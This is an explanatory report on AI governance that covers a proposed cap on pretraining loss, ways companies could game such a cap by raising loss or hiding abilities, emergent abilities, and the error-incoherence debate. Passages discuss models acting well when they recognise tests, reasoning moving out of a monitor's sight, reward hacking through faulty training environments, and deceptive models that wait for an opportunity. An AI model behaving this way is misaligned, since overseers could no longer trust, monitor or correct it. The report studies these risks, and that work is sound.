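| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
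|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index. That is about a year of progress at the rate Epoch measured. The difference arose after pretraining, when OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable.

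Anthropic has an interest in this argument and made the index that Kaplan used, but Epoch's public scores put the four models in the same order. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4.5 ends at 139.4 and its interval for o3 starts at 145.3, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

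These are extreme cases from a period when OpenAI had just discovered how much reasoning could add. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the usual size of the effect. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the pretrained version of each predicted new text (its loss). He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date.

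At a fixed loss, later models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3. Capability therefore rose 52% as fast as usual (95% interval 35% to 75%) with no improvement in pretraining. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress, so a gain of 20 points would take about three years instead of one and a half.

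Ivanov stresses that his estimate may not hold under a limit. His models came from companies that were free to improve pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Under a limit, a company would probably move its best researchers and most of its computers to whatever the rules still allowed, and capability might then rise faster than he estimated. But reinforcement learning may also yield less and less if the underlying model never improves. We can't tell from the data which effect would be larger. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which helps with Ord's worry.

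### Would the limit make models less safe?

Kaplan also fears that if the limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller and cheaper models. He thinks that could be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a high score, including tricks the designers overlooked. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

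His figures come from automated audits of four Claude models that went through this later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but this is weak evidence, as Kaplan largely concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test, which may be why it behaved well. And none of the four is the kind of model he fears, a small one with extreme amounts of reinforcement learning.

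OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That may be so, but a better monitor helps little if the important steps never appear in writing.

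### Comparing companies, and cheating

Losses reported by different AI companies can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own private code. Anthropic measured a loss of 0.313 for its first Claude model, from March 2023, while OpenAI's best model in late 2026 had a loss of 0.732. Lower loss is better on the same test, but nobody thinks Claude 1 was the better model. Outsiders can still compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves.

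Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The average loss per token is 0.90 if one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, and 0.75 if the other's splits it into 120. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to the threshold.

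This objection is easy to answer. Testers can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov used such a correction for his 19 models. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific formula and that an adjustment was not hard. A shared set of test texts would deal with the other difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a competent third party could produce one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

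Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies normally want their models to look as good as possible, but under this limit they would want a high loss, and it is usually easier to make a model look bad than good. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

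An auditor would notice that, but there are subtler methods. Kaplan mentions changing the last phase of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these could raise the loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company loses almost nothing by raising it. Making a model look weak on a capability index is riskier, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

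Overconfidence could also get a capable model past a limit on loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity, and so the lower loss, is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on eight of them and 40% on the other two, so it gets 80% right and has a loss of 0.59. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth. It gets 90% right, but its one confident mistake raises its loss to 0.70. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.65 would stop the first model and allow the second, more accurate one.

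Larsen and colleagues think auditors should read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. They admit some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to stop training its models to predict the next token, and its loss would then mean something different. Davidmanheim, who has doubts about the proposal, thinks loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives.

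### Progress that piles up behind the limit

A limit on finished models doesn't stop research. Companies could keep finding better training methods and save them until the limit rose or another company broke the agreement. Suppose the industry stopped at a loss of 0.70 for six months while its methods kept improving at the pace OpenAI recorded in 2026. When the limit ended, the loss could drop by almost 0.08 in one step, as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Spies or careless employees could also pass the methods to someone outside the agreement.

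Stein-Perlman considers this a fundamental fault and would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before they use a new model. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI leaves companies with something they can use later. If companies move computers from capability research to safety work, they can move them back, and if they delay using a model, they still have it.

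Their more damaging criticism is that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build still smarter ones despite the limit.

Even so, they favour the limit on pretraining. A delay now is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good, and companies might raise the limit slowly or keep it permanently. Obvious cheating would probably be discovered, and the companies could then amend the rule. A limit that covers only pretraining is incomplete, but this is harmful only if the limit blocks something better, and they think a first real agreement is more likely to lead to others than to block them. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted research into pretraining methods and a reasonable third party judged compliance.

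That argument depends on a belief that AI progress should slow down now. Larsen and colleagues think security and alignment research are already too far behind, so whether 0.70 is the right number hardly matters to them. Someone who doesn't think progress should slow down now needs a reason to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.60, and so far nobody has one. The loss is quite useful as a signal to examine a model more closely. Kaplan would keep it for that purpose and add scores for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

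### Speed as the trigger

A related view is that the alarm should depend on how fast capability is rising, whatever its level. As with automated AI research, the worry is that dangers will arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A trigger based on speed also avoids the need to guess which level is dangerous.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Amodei did not specify how to measure the pace. In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into alignment and protecting its models from theft. He has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days before using a new internal model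 to develop more capable AI.

A waiting period between models limits the speed of development without a capability index. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and each one helps to build the next. A 14-day wait after each model would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, so the company would finish about five models a year instead of six. The effect is modest, but outsiders could check that the company had waited by looking at the dates in its computer records.

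A trigger based on the measured speed of progress is much harder to define. Measured by the loss, progress at OpenAI became about seven times faster in early 2026, but measured by Epoch's index, it hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 points higher on the index than GPT-5.2, which was released seven months earlier. That is about 13 points a year, close to the existing trend. A rule set to trigger at five times the normal speed would have done so under the loss measure but not under Epoch's index.

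The measured acceleration also depends on the starting point. On Anthropic's index, progress appears to have become 1.86 times faster if the new trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it begins one release later, with Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues' calculation for Mythos Preview, which used another baseline, gave 2.66. Progress probably has accelerated somewhat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and linked it to reasoning models. But a rule needs a precise figure, and a company could choose a starting point that suited it.

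Public models may also be a misleading guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, a rate of roughly 42 points a year. That is about two and a half times the trend before Mythos Preview, and people outside the company only learned of it in December.

The published figures give only limited support to the suspicion that these proposals have commercial motives. A company in the lead can benefit from a rule that keeps everyone where they are, and one that relies on reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on pretraining. But Anthropic's own models lead on the kind of measure Kaplan prefers, with 179.4 for Fable 5.2 against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so a cap on it would probably stop Anthropic first. (The comparison slightly favors Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal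 settings.) And OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its losses.

Outside inspectors could help, and both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and showed how difficult such inspection can be. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

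## In what sense would unpredictability make an AI dangerous?

Pachocki proposed a limit on perplexity without knowing which abilities would appear near it. Some people find that ignorance more alarming than any ability on a company's list. But "unpredictable" can mean at least four things:

- Nobody knows which abilities the next model will have until someone has trained and tested it.
- Nobody knows what an existing model will do in a situation its testers never tried.
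- A model gives different results when it gets the same request twice.
- People know what a system will achieve but can't follow how it will get there.

A system can be unpredictable in one of these ways but not the others. Some chess programs always play the same move in the same position, but most people still can't guess what it will be.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses a video game to illustrate the problem of untried situations. AI Dungeon ran on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that had extra training for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The game was meant for one purpose but still had the full range of GPT-3's abilities, including any that nobody had thought to test.

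Variation in a language model's output is usually deliberate, because the software that runs the model picks each token partly at random. Testers can repeat a request many times and count how often each result occurs. Researchers use the same method to measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. These counts are less reassuring if a single failure would be irreversible.

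### Predicting a more intelligent system

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks he can prove that people will never be able to foresee how a superhuman system will reach its goals. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
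3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. No person is that smart, so nobody can make such predictions.

Yampolskiy concludes only that no one can predict the system's specific actions "precisely and consistently". He accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

The weakest step in Yampolskiy's argument is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. A beginner who copies moves from a chess program on his phone plays as well as the program, but that doesn't make him a grandmaster. In the same way, engineers could predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it, even if it were much smarter than them. Yampolskiy would probably reply that this isn't much help, since he cites results in computer science suggesting that people often can't find out what a complex program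 will do without running it. Engineers would also need somewhere safe to run the copy, and they would learn only how it behaves in the situations they put it in.

Chess is the standard example of what people can still predict. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win, and it did. Similarly, a spectator at a match between a grandmaster and a beginner might be 99% sure the grandmaster will win but have only a 30% chance of guessing his next move. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes."

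The spectator can be so confident because she knows what the grandmaster wants. If people don't know what an AI system is trying to achieve, they can infer from its intelligence only that it will probably succeed. That could be very good or very bad, so judging this sort of unpredictability requires some knowledge of the system's goals.

An unpredictable chess move doesn't hurt anyone, but Yampolskiy points out that most ways of reaching a desirable result have bad side effects. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI system to shorten the waiting list. The manager correctly predicts that the list will get shorter, but the system could do this by scheduling operations better or by deleting patients' names.

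Some writers think people could predict quite a lot about a world with superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects competing systems to follow economic logic and thinks their makers' values would largely determine what the world became. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds that the laws of physics rule some things out. Bostrom's forecast depends on developers being able to give a system the values they intend, and much of the worry about AI is that they may not be able to. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but can be made safer. He also expects all sufficiently intelligent systems to converge on the same instrumental goals.

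The argument does show that overseers can't expect to approve every step of a superhuman system's plan in advance. They would have to judge the system by its design and track record, as a patient judges a surgeon without knowing where each cut will go. That is a real loss of control, but it doesn't make a bad outcome likely.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The most troubling possibility for a threshold is that a new model has a dangerous ability that smaller models showed no sign of. Ganguli and colleagues described how this could happen even though a model's loss falls smoothly as developers scale it up. They compared it to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion.

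*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One case shows how experts can misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. A model of the same general design, which Google later trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than chance.

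Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model only gets credit if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
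|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each one correctly has about a 90% chance of getting none right, in which case testers would think it had no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth. When they used more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was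 correct.

This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them harmless. An attacker who gets through nine of ten steps usually hasn't broken in, so for many dangers the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. In an attack with 32 steps, like the simulated one that Anterola and colleagues use for their cyber threshold, raising the accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the chance of success from 19% to 72%. Testers should also measure the separate steps, because improvement there may give a warning while the overall score is still zero.

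Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps also occur on tests where models only choose between categories. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous scoring.

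Later work has supported parts of both positions. Schaeffer returned to the question with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which found a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if its most probable wrong answer has 20%, but wrong if that answer has 35%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made some of the jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, didn't solve this problem.

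How often forecasts work depends heavily on the tests and methods. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) was more successful. It fitted a simple formula to the scores of smaller models on twelve popular benchmarks, then used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

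That result is impressive, but it concerns abilities that the smaller models already had. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula without scores less than five points above chance, because those were too noisy. A safety tester most needs a forecast when models still score near zero. The gap in compute between the smaller models and the target model also matters. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts on one benchmark were useful only if they drew on models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

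Chance may also contribute to apparent jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting conditions. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The likelihood of success rose fairly gradually with model size, but anyone who trained just one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

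If three training runs in ten would produce some ability, a company that trains one very large model could find the ability missing, then repeat the run with the same recipe and get a model that has it. Zhao and colleagues couldn't test this on the largest models because training them many times costs too much. In their experiments, luck mattered less once models were well above the minimum size for a task.

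Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from this literature that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. They also report that models trained on the same data reach the same abilities at the same loss, including abilities nobody could have named beforehand. A company could therefore know that its new model will be about as capable as a competitor's without knowing what either can do. Training after pretraining adds to the uncertainty, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 showed.

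### Scoring how predictable a system is

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes measuring and improving the predictability of AI systems. It argues that people need to foresee whether a system's work will be correct and safe, but often don't need to know exactly what it will produce. Someone who asks for an original speech wants to know in advance that it won't insult the audience, but doesn't want to be able to predict the words.

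The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so their owners know when to leave the car at home. Two others fail without any obvious pattern, which makes them worse despite the identical average.

To put a number on this, somebody forecasts the probability that the system will succeed at each task, and the Brier score compares the forecast with the result:

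loss = (forecast probability − result)²

A forecaster's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A system's unpredictability is the lowest average loss that any permitted forecaster can achieve. Some loss may be unavoidable. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and heads counts as a success, the best strategy is to forecast 0.7 every time, and the average loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

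The word "permitted" matters because the score depends on what the forecaster knows. Two more of the imaginary cars have trouble on bends in fog. They look erratic to a forecaster who has only a map, but fairly predictable to one who also has a weather report.

The paper considers forecasts of an AI system's performance made by people, by the system itself, and by a separate program trained on the system's past results. In an experiment with GPT-3 models that reformatted data, researchers used a separate program to reject any task with less than a 1% estimated chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The models' own confidence was a slightly better guide, but using it meant running the model first. Where forecasts are good enough, operators can identify the conditions in which a system performs well and use it only in those conditions.

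In a larger follow-up, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions that were new to it. They defined 18 scales for rating what a question requires, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and used a language model to rate more than 16,000 questions on them. For each of 15 models, they then trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right.

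Zhou and colleagues measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. They think this is partly because their collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

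The method is an advance over average scores, which don't show which questions a model will get wrong. It is limited as a safety tool because it predicts correct answers rather than harmful acts, and the collection included few tasks in which a model works as an agent. A developer also needs test results from a model before using the method on it, so the method can't predict what the next model will be able to do.

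### Should surprise raise the alarm?

The best reason to treat unpredictability as a danger is that people design safeguards in advance. A company that expects questions about pathogens can train a filter to block them, but it can't train a filter for a danger nobody has imagined. Courts have a similar problem, because liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. If nobody could, the victims may get nothing, and the law gives developers little reason to be careful.

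Unpredictability isn't enough to make a system dangerous. A program that prints random letters is about as unpredictable as possible, but it is harmless unless someone connects it to something like the valves of a chemical plant. Predictability doesn't make a system safe either, since a missile that hits its target every time is more dangerous than one that often misses.

The simulated 32-step attack shows how badly a threshold on unpredictability alone could go wrong. Suppose that each model's true success rate is the one testers saw in ten runs. The table gives the lowest average loss possible for someone predicting whether the next run will succeed:

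| Model | Successful runs out of ten | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Mythos Preview | 6 | 0.24 |
| An imaginary stronger model | 10 | 0 |

A model that always breaks in is just as predictable as one that never does. A rule that blocked models at a prediction loss of 0.2 would therefore stop Mythos Preview but allow its more dangerous successor, and a company could comply by making its model better at hacking.

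A regulator would also have to decide whose forecasts to judge unpredictability against. Anthropic's staff knew how well its unreleased models scored months before anyone outside did, so a model's abilities could be expected inside the company and still surprise everyone else. A company might claim to have expected everything if its own forecasts were the standard. Using outsiders' forecasts would give companies a reason to share information, although secrecy alone could then make a model look unpredictable.

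A more workable rule would test whether a company understands what it is building. Before training a model, the company would record how likely the model is to reach each capability threshold. If it gave a 10% chance to an ability that then appeared, its Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) would be 0.81, compared with 0.04 if it had said 80%. Several bad misses would be a good reason to slow down and examine the next model more carefully, even if none of the abilities was catastrophic. The Brier score also discourages cheating to some extent, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

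Companies train few frontier models, so it could take years to tell bad forecasting from bad luck. Forecasters also can't give probabilities for abilities that nobody has thought to list.

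## Do AI failures become more predictable as models improve?

People who use a model need to know how it will fail, because predictable errors are easier to guard against. If a clerk always misreads sevens as ones, a colleague only has to check the sevens, but if he makes a different mistake every day, the colleague has to check everything. In a powerful AI system, errors that are always in the same direction could also mean that the system is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, while scattered errors look more like accidents.

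Many accounts of AI catastrophe feature a system that consistently pursues one wrong goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that such systems were likely. He argued that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is a very strict requirement, and that it should become harder to meet as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

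His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what they do. Those that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. This is weak evidence about AI, both because so few people took part and because simple things are easier to describe with one goal. A thermostat, for example, seems perfectly coherent because it can only do one thing.

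### Bias and variance

He later helped to turn the idea into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error repeats from run to run and how much of it changes. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average from run to run. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its average result is right and all of its error comes from scatter.

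The arithmetic is easiest for a single software test, which a model's code either passes (1) or fails (0). If the code passes in a fraction p of runs, the average result is p, which is 1 − p short of the target of 1. Bias² is therefore (1 − p)², and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the fraction of error due to variance is p, the pass rate.

| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
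|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate. A model that never succeeds gets 0, and a model that fails once in ten runs gets 0.9, so a model can have a high value while making very few errors.

Pooling many questions changes this. Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error. Suppose two models each take ten tests and pass 90% of the time overall. The first always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth, so its error never varies and its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in 90% of its runs, so its incoherence is 0.9. This difference is useful to measure, because the first model's owner knows which task to give to someone else.

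A pooled score can still be misleading about progress. If a model always fails one test and passes another half the time, its total error is 1.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.17. If an update makes it pass the first test every time, the total error falls to 0.5 and the incoherence rises to 0.5. Incoherence rises because the consistent failure is gone, even though the model is no more erratic on either test.

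### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The main experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

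In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the science questions, incoherence rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones got more answers right. Hägele and colleagues also give an example, chosen for its high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

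Hard questions take longer to think about, so length might just reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent.

That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any reasoner would show it.

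Larger reasoning budgets had a different effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models used the extra reasoning to catch mistakes. Averaging several attempts worked better, since it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. For the test that a model passes in 90% of its runs, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error from 0.1 to 0.02. But averaging isn't possible for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

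### Does size help?

The results for model size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

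The share of error due to inconsistency rose most clearly in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, their systematic errors shrank faster than their inconsistent ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

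Part of the trend in language models may come from the formula for error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the formula replaces squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a Qwen3 model answers a question 30 times, choosing the right option 18 times and the same wrong option 12 times, its error-incoherence is above 0.99 with the settings Hägele and colleagues used. If it chooses the wrong option 18 times and the right one 12 times, the figure is 0.67, although the answers are just as divided.

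In this example, the measure counts nearly all the error as variance once the most common answer is right. Larger models are right more often, so their scores can rise for that reason alone. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues also found cases where the measure gives counterintuitive results (*An Investigation of Model Coherence*, 2026). When they reanalysed the raw data, most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. Hägele and colleagues got similar curves from a version based on squared differences, but that version also tends to rise with accuracy, as it does for the single software test.

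### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, developers should worry relatively more about goals they teach by mistake, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing, than about an AI that perfectly optimises for a goal of its own.

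That last case is a large exception. All the tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives were meaningfully wrong for these tasks. Where an objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets better at what its training actually rewarded. So the experiments provide little evidence about one of the main ways a model could come to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

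RobertM (2026) made the most detailed criticism in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper defines "incoherence" in a technical sense but draws conclusions that only follow from the ordinary one. For example, if a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all of its error is variance, but RobertM saw no reason to feel reassured that such a model wouldn't pursue goals against people's interests.

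Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position. If the model pursued a goal that nobody trained into it, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, so the copies would be less likely to work towards the same bad outcome. He also thought measured trends in small systems were a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, since trends in loss had often held from toy models to very capable ones.

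They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to get what they want. RobertM thought the paper had more or less assumed them away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That seems right only if the tests give the model that chance. A deceptive model waiting for a better opportunity would make few errors, mostly ordinary slips, so it could get a high error-incoherence score and look harmless.

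RobertM pointed out that the incoherence of Gemma 3's errors fell as the models grew in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein countered that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the artificial task, linked greater intelligence to more incoherence, and only the language-model results were mixed. This isn't a strong defence, because people actually use language models, while the other evidence comes from an opinion poll and a set of tiny networks.

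RobertM also endorsed an older objection to the survey, that coherence has little to do with the power to do harm. People are far less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas whenever they bleach a sink. An incoherent AI system could likewise do great damage if it were powerful enough.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues distinguish the make-up of errors from their frequency and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They also removed a line saying that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised that they had written the post hastily, but he stood by the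 paper.

The link between longer tasks and more scattered errors still holds after the dispute, at least as a correlation. The claim about model size has much weaker support, and neither is strong evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

### When different answers are harmless

A model can also vary its answers without being confused. It may interpret a question differently each time if the question has two reasonable readings, or reasonably pick at random if it must choose between two options and prefers neither. Graham and colleagues call these cases ambiguity and indifference, and wrote 175 short questions designed to rule them out. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that nobody could sincerely hold at once.

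Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average. Each took the same position in all 20 attempts on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that researchers had trained to misbehave in some narrow way were much less consistent. One that had been trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked to describe itself.

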